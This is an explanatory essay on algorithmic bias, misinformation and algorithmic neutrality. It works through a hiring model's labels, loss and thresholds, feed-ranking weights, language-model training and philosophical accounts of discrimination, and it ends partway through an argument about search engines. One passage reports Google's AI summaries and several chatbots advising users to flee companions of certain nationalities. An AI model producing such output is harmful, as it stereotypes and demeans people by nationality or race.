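# Algorithmic Bias, Misinformation and the Question of Neutral Algorithms

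## How these systems learn, rank and generate

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in a computer system's output, usually one that leaves some group of people worse off without good reason. Examples include a screening program that scores women's job applications below equally good ones from men, and a translation service that translates a genderless pronoun as "he" for some occupations and "she" for others. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers all study the subject, but they do not all mean the same thing by "bias". The subject is of interest partly because people tend to expect machines to be neutral, since a calculation has no emotions or personal interests.

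An algorithm is a sequence of steps that a computer carries out. Programmers once wrote all the steps themselves, and they mostly still do for payroll and tax software. In machine learning, they write a procedure that works out a rule from examples. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses object recognition to explain the appeal of this approach. People easily recognize the objects in a scene but cannot write down all the rules they use, so engineers give the computer many pictures with the objects already named. Much of the software that screens job applicants, orders social media feeds and answers questions now uses the same approach.

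### From old files to a hiring decision

Suppose a firm wants software to screen applicants for sales jobs, and has files on 1,000 people it hired over the past ten years. These files are the training data, the examples from which the system learns patterns. Someone at the firm has already decided how far back to go, which offices to include, and which facts about each person to record. Barocas and colleagues use a toy version of this case with just two such facts, a college grade average and an interview score. The files show how the firm's hires turned out, but recording more facts about them wouldn't show how the people it rejected would have done.

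Next the firm needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The firm wants to know whether someone will be a good employee, but no column in the table records that. It might instead use the average performance review after two years, or the number of sales closed. Reviews reflect any prejudices the managers had, and sales figures reflect any the customers had. Barocas and colleagues consider the choice of label especially serious, because a biased label is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the firm meant to predict. They add that many such targets did not exist until somebody needed one. For instance, the lending business created the concept of creditworthiness, which is not an inherent property of a person like height.

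Suppose the firm decides to predict review scores, marked out of 100. It then picks a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns training data into a model. In a simple model, the predicted score is a fixed amount, plus a set number of points for each grade point and another set number for each interview point. The algorithm searches for the three numbers that best fit the old files. The best fit is defined by the loss function, a formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts during training.

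The formula used to measure a model's errors, called the loss, can change which applicants are selected. Suppose three past hires had identical grades and interview scores but received review scores of 60, 60 and 90, and the model can predict any score for that combination. Predicting the mean, 70, minimizes the total squared error, while predicting the median, 60, minimizes the total absolute error. A new applicant with the same grades and interview score would therefore pass a cutoff of 65 under the first formula but not the second.

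What comes out of training is the model, the learned rule that takes an input and returns a score, a ranking, a text or an image. In this case it might be:

predicted review = 20 + (10 × grade average) + (4 × interview score)

An applicant with a grade average of 3.5 and an interview score of 6 gets 20 + 35 + 24 = 79. Another, with 3.0 and 8, gets 20 + 30 + 32 = 82. Engineers call the fitted numbers weights or parameters. A large modern model has vastly more of them and a much more complicated formula, but it too consists of numbers adjusted in training. Before relying on the model, the firm would normally test it on files kept out of the training, and someone would again have to decide what counts as a pass. Barocas and colleagues point out that an overall error rate of 5 per cent can hide terrible performance for a minority group.

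A score has an effect only when someone ties an action to it, and the threshold is the score above which the system recommends or takes that action. With a threshold of 80, only the second applicant goes through; at 78, both do. The firm may simply choose a threshold that fills its vacancies, or it may weigh the costs of its mistakes. Suppose the model returns the probability *p* that an applicant will do well, and the firm judges a bad hire three times as costly as a good applicant turned away. Hiring then has an expected cost of 3 × (1 − *p*), and rejecting has an expected cost of *p*, so hiring has the lower expected cost only when *p* is above 0.75. If the firm thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would drop to 0.5. The training data cannot settle which threshold is right, because it records what happened to people, not how much a missed chance should count.

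The last choice is whether crossing the threshold leads to a job offer, an interview, or only a number on a screen that the recruiter may ignore. *Machine Learning (CSE 446)*, a set of university lecture slides (Smith, 2017), lists the sample, the labels, the definition of the task, the input features and the loss function as places where bias can get in. The threshold and the use of the score belong on that list too. Smith also notes that a system in use can affect its own future inputs, as this one would once the new hires' reviews went into next year's files.

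### Ranking posts

A recommender is the software that selects and orders what a user sees on a feed, a video site or an online shop. It works much like the hiring model, with posts in place of applicants. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers the eligible posts from a user's friends, pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Further models predict how the user will respond to each post, including how likely the user is to scroll past it, and the system sorts the posts by a relevance score. The label is engagement, meaning what the user does from moment to moment, such as clicking, commenting or watching for a minute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a company may want advertising revenue or contented users who come back, but it uses engagement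 because it can record a click at once and has no good way to trace a single post's effect on either goal. Engagement is a stand-in, as the performance review was, and companies have had to change stand-ins that went wrong. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with lurid thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time.

Since users can respond in many ways, the platform has to say how much each response is worth. X, in a public code release that it updated in May 2026, describes a model that predicts the probability of fifteen different actions for every post and then adds them up:

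final score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting or reporting the author has a negative weight. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, but the sum still needs weights, and a small change in them can reorder a feed. In 2023, when the platform was still Twitter, it published code with an older set of weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a pleasant post and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. If a retweet is worth 1 point and only likes and replies are counted, the post scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077. A provocative post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1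 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28 and ranks higher. If a reply were worth the same as a retweet, the scores would be 0.051 and 0.02, and the pleasant post would rank higher with the same predictions about the user.

### Generating text

Given some text, a language model returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust its weights to improve its guesses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". If the next word is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 5 per cent, the usual loss function (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) gives a loss of about 3.0.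 At 60 per cent, the loss is about 0.5. The label is whatever word the writer put next, so labels are free and almost unlimited, but nobody has marked which sentences are true or fair. People still shape the material. OpenAI says it filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, among other things.

Pre-training produces a model that can continue text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that human or automated graders prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. Developers may train the model further on examples chosen for a particular field. They may also have people judge its outputs and reward the kind they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and computer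 code, where a program can check the answer, they can reward correctness directly. Programs cannot check the answers to most questions about politics, history or other people, so training on these relies more on graders' judgement.

Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer. Google says its ordinary search ranking fetches relevant pages and the system then builds a response from their contents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may first turn one question into several searches. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, might lead to a search for the best herbicides. ChatGPT similarly rewrites a user's question into queries for outside search providers, and OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that the results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. An answer produced this way depends on both a search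 ranking and the model's weights, and a mistake can come from either.

### What "the algorithm" refers to

Arguments about "the algorithm" often go wrong because the word can mean the learning algorithm, the trained model, or the organisation that uses the model. In the hiring case, the learning algorithm is a method for fitting a line. It contains nothing about salespeople or colleges, and would produce a different model from another firm's files. The model is the formula with 20, 10 and 4 in it. The firm chose reviews as the label and set the cutoff at 80. When a rejected applicant says that the algorithm is biased and the vendor replies that it is only mathematics, both may be right, because the applicant is describing the formula and the vendor is describing the fitting method. Neither is addressing the firm's choice of label and cutoff.

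Some patterns in data are knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and others are stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink. Barocas and colleagues observe that learning algorithms have no general way to tell the two apart, because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgement. Even an algorithm designed without assumptions about women will therefore reproduce stereotypes about them that run through its training data, unless someone intervenes.

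The word "algorithm" is used even more loosely for large platforms, where a feed's "algorithm" is a suite of them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes. Some complaints about feeds are about the company's business model. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that companies tune their feeds to maximise measures like session length and return visits, because these represent attention that they can sell to advertisers. Better engagement predictions would not change that aim. For chatbots, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A refusal to answer might therefore come from the model's weights or from a filter that the company added afterwards.

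### False content and intent

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads in order to deceive, and an honest error is a falsehood that someone passes on believing it is true. A campaigner who invents a story that a polling station has moved, to keep people from voting, is spreading disinformation, but a neighbour who believes the story and repeats it is making an honest error. Some writers use "misinformation" only for honest errors. The wider sense suits software better, because a recommender that puts the story at the top of a feed has no access to the poster's motives, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything when it produces the same sentence. The definition includes "misleading" because true statements can also give a false impression, as when a headline reports only the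 one bad year in a decade of good ones.

Bias and misinformation are different faults, since an accurate record can document an unjust practice. But they get into these systems in much the same way. Software trained to match records or please its users will pass on whatever is unjust or false in those records and preferences, unless something in its design prevents it.

People must choose an algorithm's data, label, loss function and threshold, which raises the question of whether any algorithm can be neutral. A second question is how biases and false beliefs already in the world pass through such a system, and why they sometimes come out stronger.

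## What counts as bias, and when it wrongs someone

To call something biased is to say that it departs from some standard, and people who argue about a biased algorithm often have different standards in mind. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) illustrate this with two American professions. Women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, but whether either reflects an injustice depends on a moral standard for how such jobs should be distributed and on facts about how people came to hold them. They add that a shortage of women is more likely than a shortage of men to reflect discrimination, given the history of workplace discrimination against women.

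### Three standards and a picture of a nurse

Machine-learning researchers use "bias" in one sense that carries no criticism. Suppose a program has three examples, in which 1 goes with 2, 2 goes with 4 and 3 goes with 6, and it must predict what goes with 4. Most people would answer 8, but infinitely many curves pass through those three points, and some of them give 7 or 500. A program that treated all these curves alike could not predict anything, so it must favor some rules over others, such as straight lines over other curves. Researchers call this preference inductive bias. It departs from indifference among all the rules that fit the data, a standard no useful learner could meet.

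In a second sense, an output is biased if it departs systematically from the facts. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, while one that is off at random in either direction is only imprecise. In a third sense, an output is biased if it departs from how people ought to be treated. Danks and London call these statistical bias and moral bias, and stress that an output can have one without the other.

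Suppose that women make up 88 per cent of a country's nurses and 96 per cent of the nurses in an image generator's training images. If the generator receives 100 requests for a picture of a nurse, it could show 88 women to match the workforce, 96 to match its training images, or 50 to show the sexes equally.

| Women in 100 pictures | Compared with the workforce | Compared with the training images | Compared with equal numbers |
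|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 8 too few | 38 too many |
| 96 | 8 too many | 0 | 46 too many |
| 50 | 38 too few | 46 too few | 0 |

Every row shows a departure from at least one standard, so no setting is unbiased by all three. All three generators would also need inductive bias to draw a nurse who does not appear in the training images. One example of inductive bias is a tendency to treat neighbouring pixels as parts of the same object.

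The right standard depends on what the pictures are for. An illustrator working on a report about hospital staffing would want the workforce figure. The share of women in nursing varies between countries, so the illustrator would also need to choose which country's figure to use. The designer of a careers leaflet for schoolchildren might want equal numbers of men and women, because children could take the pictures as a hint about who is welcome in the job. Matching the training images is harder to defend, since they are whatever pictures the developer collected. Danks and London make the same point about a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which might be statistically unbiased for driving there and badly biased for driving across the United States.

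### Whether "biased" is already an accusation

In an influential definition from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. They count discrimination as unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A glitch that deletes one woman's job application is not bias in this sense, because it is not systematic. Nor is a lender's program biased if it consistently turns down people who have never repaid a loan, because its grounds are reasonable.

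Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by where it comes from. Pre-existing bias was in society, or in the designers' attitudes, before anyone built the system, as when a firm trains a hiring model on reviews by sexist managers. Technical bias comes from the limits or workings of the technology. If a recruiter's screen shows ten applicants at a time in alphabetical order, people called Young will get less attention than people called Adams, though nobody is prejudiced against them. Emergent bias appears only in use, as circumstances change. A screening program built for door-to-door sales might still reward a driving licence after the firm has moved its sales online, and so exclude people whose disabilities prevent them from driving. *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* (Stinson 2025) similarly connects morally important bias to statistical biases, and mentions recommender systems as a case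 where critics have located the fault in the algorithm itself.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition rules out harmless bias. Danks and London use the word in what they call an older, more neutral way, which allows some biases to be harmless or even helpful. One of their examples is a statistically biased estimator, which can be more reliable when data is scarce. Suppose the hiring firm wants to estimate the long-run average review score at a small office where it has made only two hires, who scored 98 and 82. Their average is 90, while the whole firm's is 70. Because two scores are weak evidence, a statistician might give the office's average a weight of 0.2 and the firm's a weight of 0.8, which produces an estimate of 18 + 56 = 74. If the office's true average is 75, this method gives 71 on average, so it has a bias of 4 points. But if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15,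 the simple average of two scores typically misses by about 11 points, and the biased method misses by only about 4.5.

Other biases are corrective. Danks and London imagine a prediction algorithm that helps to allocate healthcare, and so affects who will be healthy in future. Its designers might deliberately train it on data that reflects the distribution they think is just, so that it would depart from the statistics to meet a moral standard. Sometimes a trait such as sex carries statistical information that a legal or moral standard forbids a decision-maker to use. The decision-maker must then either break the standard or accept less accurate predictions.

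Much current writing does not separate these senses. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines the term to cover "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance. That definition suits a broad survey of complaints, but an inaccurate system and an unjust one may need opposite repairs. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* raises a political objection to the morally loaded use of the term. When activists or regulators call an algorithm biased, they make moral demands on other people, perhaps to fix the algorithm or compensate its victims. The paper argues that such demands need a public justification, and that critics should not impose an egalitarian conception of bias on others. Critics can accept the need for justification and still call systems biased, as long as they state and defend their standard.

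### Kinds of harm and kinds of discrimination

Some biased outputs deprive people of a job, a loan or their freedom. Researchers call this allocative harm, because the system helps allocate benefits and burdens. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays people, for instance when it stereotypes them or leaves them out. An image generator that never draws a male nurse leaves out the men who do that work, even though it takes nobody's job away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a 2013 finding by Latanya Sweeney that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result about an arrest record.

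Newer cases involve chatbots and search summaries. In August 2026 people began typing "I am alone with" and a nationality into Google and posting the AI-written summaries. Capoccia (2026) reports in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that one user who named an Indian or a Chinese companion was advised to move at once to a crowded public place, and to call the local emergency contact if in danger. Saliou (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, and reported racist biases in all three chatbots. The harm is representational, though it could become allocative if, for example, a landlord took the warning seriously.

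Lawyers use a different distinction, in which direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports an alleged example, in which former employees of a start-up in Alsace accuse the company of using AI to develop recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies this. Direct discrimination does not require hostility, so an employer who used sex as an input only because it improved the predictions would also be discriminating directly.

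Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means using, without adequate justification, a rule that does not mention a group but disproportionately excludes its members. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court recognised such a claim against a minimum height for prison guards, which kept out far more women than men. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson 2021) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the legal norm. The weak version requires an employer only to show that the rule best serves its ordinary goals. The strong version also requires the gain to be large enough to justify the exclusion. A test that raised sales by 1 per cent but shut out most Black applicants might pass the weak version and fail the strong one.

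A model with no column for sex would normally count as discriminating only indirectly, if at all, but some philosophers dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about a model that learns to favour programmers with mathematics degrees. Society steers men into mathematics and women away from it. If being steered like this is part of what it is to be a man or a woman, then the model takes account of sex when it rewards the degree.

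### What makes a biased output wrong

Neither distinction explains why discrimination is wrong. Philosophers mostly developed their explanations with human discriminators in mind, and some of these explanations fit a machine better than others. For example, a screening model might score women below equally good men because it learned from reviews written by prejudiced managers, even though nobody who built or bought the model wanted this result.

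Harm-based accounts, such as Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's, fit this case easily. They hold that discrimination is wrong because it makes people's lives go worse, and some versions give extra weight to people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. A rejected woman loses the salary whether or not anyone disliked her. But if she finds a better job the following week, she still seems to have a complaint against the firm, and that complaint is hard to explain by harm alone. Eidelson raises another problem for the version that favours the badly off. The firm might do more for them by keeping its methods and giving the money it saved to the very poorest, who would rarely come close to being hired anyway, but this would not answer the rejected applicant's complaint.

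In his earlier book *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it fails to respect people as persons, whose interests matter and who make their own choices. The screening model cannot respect or disrespect anyone, so any disrespect must come from the people who build or use it. A manager who learned about women's lower scores and decided that fixing them was not worth a week's work would clearly show disrespect. If nobody knew and nobody had been careless, there would be no disrespect on this account, even though women lost jobs because of their sex.

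Deborah Hellman's first account depends less on anyone's state of mind. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when it treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in a particular society, and an act can demean without anyone intending it to. The warnings about being alone with a foreigner plausibly demean foreigners, since Google publishes them to people who know the stereotype. A low number in a recruiter's database is much less clearly demeaning, especially if the applicant never sees it. The account therefore seems better suited to representational harm than to unnoticed errors of allocation.

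Hellman's second account, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), concerns the history behind the data. She argues that there is a moral reason against any action that compounds an earlier injustice. An actor compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off. In one example, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge her more for life insurance, and the abuse will then cost her money as well. In another, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for her poor skills compounds that injustice, even though the employer has judged her skills accurately.

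The reason against compounding injustice applies even in cases that better data cannot fix. Correcting the records would help in the screening model, where the managers' prejudice made them false, but not in Aliyah's case, where they are true. Hellman thinks this reason is significant but that other reasons can outweigh it, and she accepts that in hiring and lending it may make a difference only at the margin. If the firm's threshold is 80, it might tip the decision for an applicant who scores 79, but probably not for one who scores 50. An insurer that spared Amy might lose customers to rivals that did not, so Hellman thinks a law may be necessary.

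Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that denies a prisoner early release because a personality test shows a trait that predicts violence. The prisoner has this trait because of childhood abuse. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone equally badly off and equally dangerous. He grants that charging Amy more because of her abuse seems worse, but he thinks this is because the higher price expresses a kind of acceptance of the abuse. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ. A needless height rule for prison guards is a harder case for her, because past injustice did not make women shorter than men, so her principle cannot explain what is wrong with the rule.

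Eidelson's own explanation concerns future effects. Inequality along lines of race or sex does more damage than equally large inequality that doesn't follow those lines, because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates hardship among people whose lives are already linked. Selecting people accurately on merit tends to preserve this pattern, since people who had worse opportunities will on average have weaker qualifications. Even a perfectly accurate model is therefore open to objection. Real models are worse, because talented people from disadvantaged groups tend to look less like previous top performers, and a model that favours low-risk candidates will miss many of them. But because the argument depends on consequences, it could support stricter lending criteria if a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes.

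For a model without intentions, Eidelson's explanation is easier to defend than compounding. The firm may not know which effects of which injustices lie behind a score, but it can much more easily count whom it hires. Hellman says that a well-supported suspicion of injustice is enough, though the reason weakens as the suspicion does. The firm must still be using the injustice in some sense, however, and it may see only a number. Eidelson's explanation leaves out any wrong done to the particular woman whom the screening model underrated. Her complaint is that she was as good as the men and the firm treated her as worse, and it would stand even if the overall pattern of hiring were equal.

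### Responsibility without intent

The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether to call AI racist. Patrick Charlier, director of the Belgian equality body Unia, told the broadcaster BX1 in June that "artificial intelligence can be racist". Hugues Bersini, a computer science professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles, says that racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings toward foreigners, and that AI has neither feelings nor intentions. He also thinks that calling AI racist absolves software developers, "who are the only ones truly responsible".

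Bersini and Charlier could agree about everything a given system does. Bersini uses "racist" to describe an attitude, as the disrespect account would, while Charlier's remark makes most sense as a description of outputs, which can harm or demean people whatever produced them. If the word describes outputs, designers can test for racism, and good intentions are no defence. A company using the system would have to correct it or stop using it, even if a supplier made the mistake. If the word describes attitudes, investigators need to ask the people who selected the data and wrote the software what they knew and what they neglected to check.

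Bersini is right that a machine cannot take the blame, but calling it racist need not excuse anyone, just as calling a bridge dangerous does not usually excuse its engineers. His claim that only developers are responsible is also too narrow, because the authorities that use an algorithm can be responsible too. Élise Degrave, a professor of digital law at the University of Namur, gives The Brussels Times the example of an administration that sets an algorithm to prioritise fraud detection in a poor neighbourhood, which exposes its residents to more inspections than people in wealthier areas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tool that wrongly labels more Black than white prisoners as likely to reoffend. This seems unfair to the Black prisoners if the label keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services. The developer's software could be identical in both cases,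 with the authorities using the label differently.

Intent still affects how much blame someone deserves. An employer that sets out to exclude women is worse than one that failed to test its software, and an employer that tested carefully and missed an obscure fault may deserve no blame. Even the careful employer should stop using the model once it learns of the fault, and reconsider the people it rejected. Degrave recommends testing for bias before deployment and having independent audits, which would also make it harder for a company to say it could not have known.

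Victims of algorithmic discrimination often cannot know that it happened. Unia has received relatively few complaints explicitly about it, although reports involving AI in employment have begun to arrive. Nadine Brauns, who works on policy there, says that automated systems make discrimination harder to prove because the criteria behind a decision are harder to identify. A rejected applicant rarely sees her own score, let alone the score of an equally qualified man, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

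## What it would mean for an algorithm to be neutral

Companies accused of bias often answer that their algorithms are neutral. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". A year earlier, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil had written that "there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". The philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023) quotes both remarks in *Algorithmic neutrality*. They don't necessarily conflict, because Pichai was saying that Google shows whatever it judges most relevant to the search terms, and O'Neil could believe him and still think that ranking by relevance is a moral matter.

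Calling an algorithm neutral can mean at least five things. The hiring firm could claim any of them about its model, which predicts review scores from grades and interviews.

| Claim | What it says about the hiring model | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | The model has no values, and good or bad comes only from its users | Below |
| Blindness | It ignores sex, race and other protected traits | "How samples, labels and proxies bring bias into a model" |
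| Equal statistics | It treats groups equally by some measure, such as the share of each that it passes | "Why statistical standards of fairness conflict" |
| Value-freedom | Only considerations that bear on truth shaped it | "Whether learning from data can be free of values" |
| Aim-relative neutrality | It serves its stated aim, and no other value affects its scores | Below |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The firm's formula does not use sex as an input, so it is blind in the simplest sense. But suppose interviewers give women 6 on average and equally able men 7. The formula awards 4 points for each interview mark, so women will score on average 4 points less than equally able men with the same grades, and fewer of them will reach a cutoff of 80. The firm could equalise the pass rates by lowering the cutoff for women, but then its procedure would no longer be blind.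 Political even-handedness is narrower because it concerns only one kind of value, and "Whether a chatbot can be politically neutral" discusses it.

### Tools and their users

Someone can use a knife to peel an orange for a starving person or to kill an innocent one, and the knife itself seems no better or worse either way. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who makes the same point about algorithms when she writes that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example is GPS, which its inventors meant for launching nuclear missiles and which now helps deliver pizzas.

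Many people take this view for granted, but few philosophers have argued for it at length. The clearest exception is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 chapter called "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs Pitt's argument like this:

1. An artifact contains values, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
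2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt thinks of a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, of a kind that moves people to act. He asks his readers to find the value in a drawing of a bridge. The drawing gives measurements such as the height and the depth of the roadbed, but none of them is a value. Nor is there a value to point to in the finished bridge, which is bricks and stone. People also disagree about what an artifact stands for. A university president may see a football stadium as a symbol of prestige and a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain. Pitt grants that engineers make value judgements, for instance about how much evidence of safety is enough, but he calls this trivial because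 everyone who makes decisions does the same. He also writes that "Machines don't make you do anything," and worries that people will blame technology for their own acts.

Pitt chose a bridge because the best-known argument against his view, in the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), also uses bridges. Winner described some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks for decades, deliberately made them too low for buses, which made it hard for Black and poor New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. If he is right, the overpasses had the effect of a segregation law without any politician having to propose or defend one.

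Winner distinguished designs like this one, which settle an issue in a particular community, from technologies that seem to require particular political relationships wherever people adopt them. A design can also have political effects without an obvious political purpose, as in Winner's example of a tomato harvester, developed at the University of California from the late 1940s, that replaced picking by hand. Winner saw some wisdom in the reply that what matters is the surrounding social or economic system, because it corrects people who look only at the device.

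The story about the bridges may be false. The sociologist Bernward Joerges concluded in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that it is counterfactual. In a later preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner stood by his account of Moses's motives, but said the bridges can inspire a search for other examples whatever one thinks of them. Heyndels argues that the philosophical question doesn't depend on the history, because Pitt says that artifacts *cannot* embody values, and the mere possibility of a bridge built for the purpose Winner described would refute him. That seems right, but anyone who cites the bridges as evidence of how segregation worked in New York needs the story to be true.

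Miller disputes both of Pitt's premises. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never notice what the bars are for. Miller thinks such designs work well partly because people overlook them, so a value can be in an artifact without being recognisable. Miller also offers a test to show that people can still find values in artifacts. An artifact embodies a value if it has a function laden with that value, if the function needs certain physical features to work well, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. The bench passes if the bars have no other good purpose. If they also help frail people to stand up, the test doesn't settle whether the bench embodies the value, because Miller offers it only as a sufficient condition.

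Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artifacts last. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging up much of it, though the original builders could have planned for lifts. Old software can be just as hard to change. Organisations keep running programs whose authors have left, because nobody remaining knows what every line is for and a replacement might break something.

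Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Someone with the right training may be able to identify a value that most people overlook. A programmer, for example, might be able to tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artifacts as mere physical objects. A bridge has a weight and a colour, but it also has a function, which it can perform well or badly. Historians and sociologists routinely gather evidence about what things are for, and someone who learns that a bench has spikes to keep homeless people off has also found a value. Functions need not be intended. In 2009 two people posted a video of an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that such a product can go against the value of fairness by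 adding to social inequality, even if its designers meant no harm.

### A sorting routine and a hiring model

As Heyndels points out, people can reject the tool claim without thinking that every artifact has values in it, and algorithms vary a lot in this respect. A sorting routine takes a list and a rule for comparing two items, and returns the list in order. The same routine can order job applicants by score, hospital patients by urgency or songs by length. Fry's remark is close to the truth here. But the routine also has to handle ties, and many routines leave tied items in their original order. If the applicants are listed alphabetically, Adams will stay above Young whenever they tie. A user can easily fix this by shuffling the list first.

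The trained hiring model is much less flexible. Its weights were set to find people whom one firm's managers would rate highly. Miller's test is about physical features, but the weights play the same part in the model as the bars do on a bench. The model would not work without them, and it is hard to think of another reason for having exactly those weights. A second firm that bought the model would also get the preferences of the first firm's managers. It could change the threshold or decide what happens to applicants who pass, but it would have to train a new model to apply its own view of a good employee.

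Pitt could reply that the preferences belong to the managers and the formula is only three numbers. He would be right that the formula is not to blame. But the tool claim implies that only the second firm's own values matter, and if the managers were prejudiced, the scores would still reflect their prejudice even if the firm had good intentions. The two programs should therefore be judged differently. The learning algorithm that fitted the three numbers is closer to the sorting routine, though its loss function already weights some errors more heavily than others.

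### Serving an aim and nothing else

Aim-relative neutrality is closer to what Pichai was claiming. Phillips-Brown calls a value external if it is not part of a system's aim, and counts the system as neutral only when no external value influences its results. The idea comes from ordinary cases. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local attractions is not neutral if he keeps taking them to shops that pay him a commission. A photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes is not neutral either, because protecting the currency is not part of its aim, which is to copy. A hiring algorithm that aims to rank people by their qualifications is not neutral if race, politics or family connections affect the ranking.

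Whether an algorithm is neutral depends on what counts as its aim. If a search engine's aim were to make money for its company, it could sell the top places to the highest bidder and still be neutral. Phillips-Brown avoids this result with a distinction from the philosopher Jessie Munton. Making a profit is something search companies happen to do, whereas returning relevant results is part of being a search engine. The distinction works well for search engines and photocopiers, but it is harder to apply to a social media feed because people agree less about what a feed is for.

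The definition also takes the aim as given, however bad the aim or its consequences. When the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Clarence Thomas asked about an algorithm that works the same way for people interested in pilaf and people interested in videos from the terrorist group ISIS. If the aim is to match users' interests, such an algorithm is neutral in this sense, but that does not show that anyone should be content with it.

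### Why a search engine cannot be neutral

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can meet this standard. The argument has five steps:

1. The aim of a search engine is relevance, so it is neutral only if no other value affects how it ranks pages.
2. Relevance has several dimensions.
3. No way of weighting these dimensions is privileged, so for some pairs of pages neither is more relevant overall, and they are not equally relevant either.
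4. A search engine must still put one page of such a pair above the other.
5. So something other than relevance helps to decide the order, and the search engine is not neutral.

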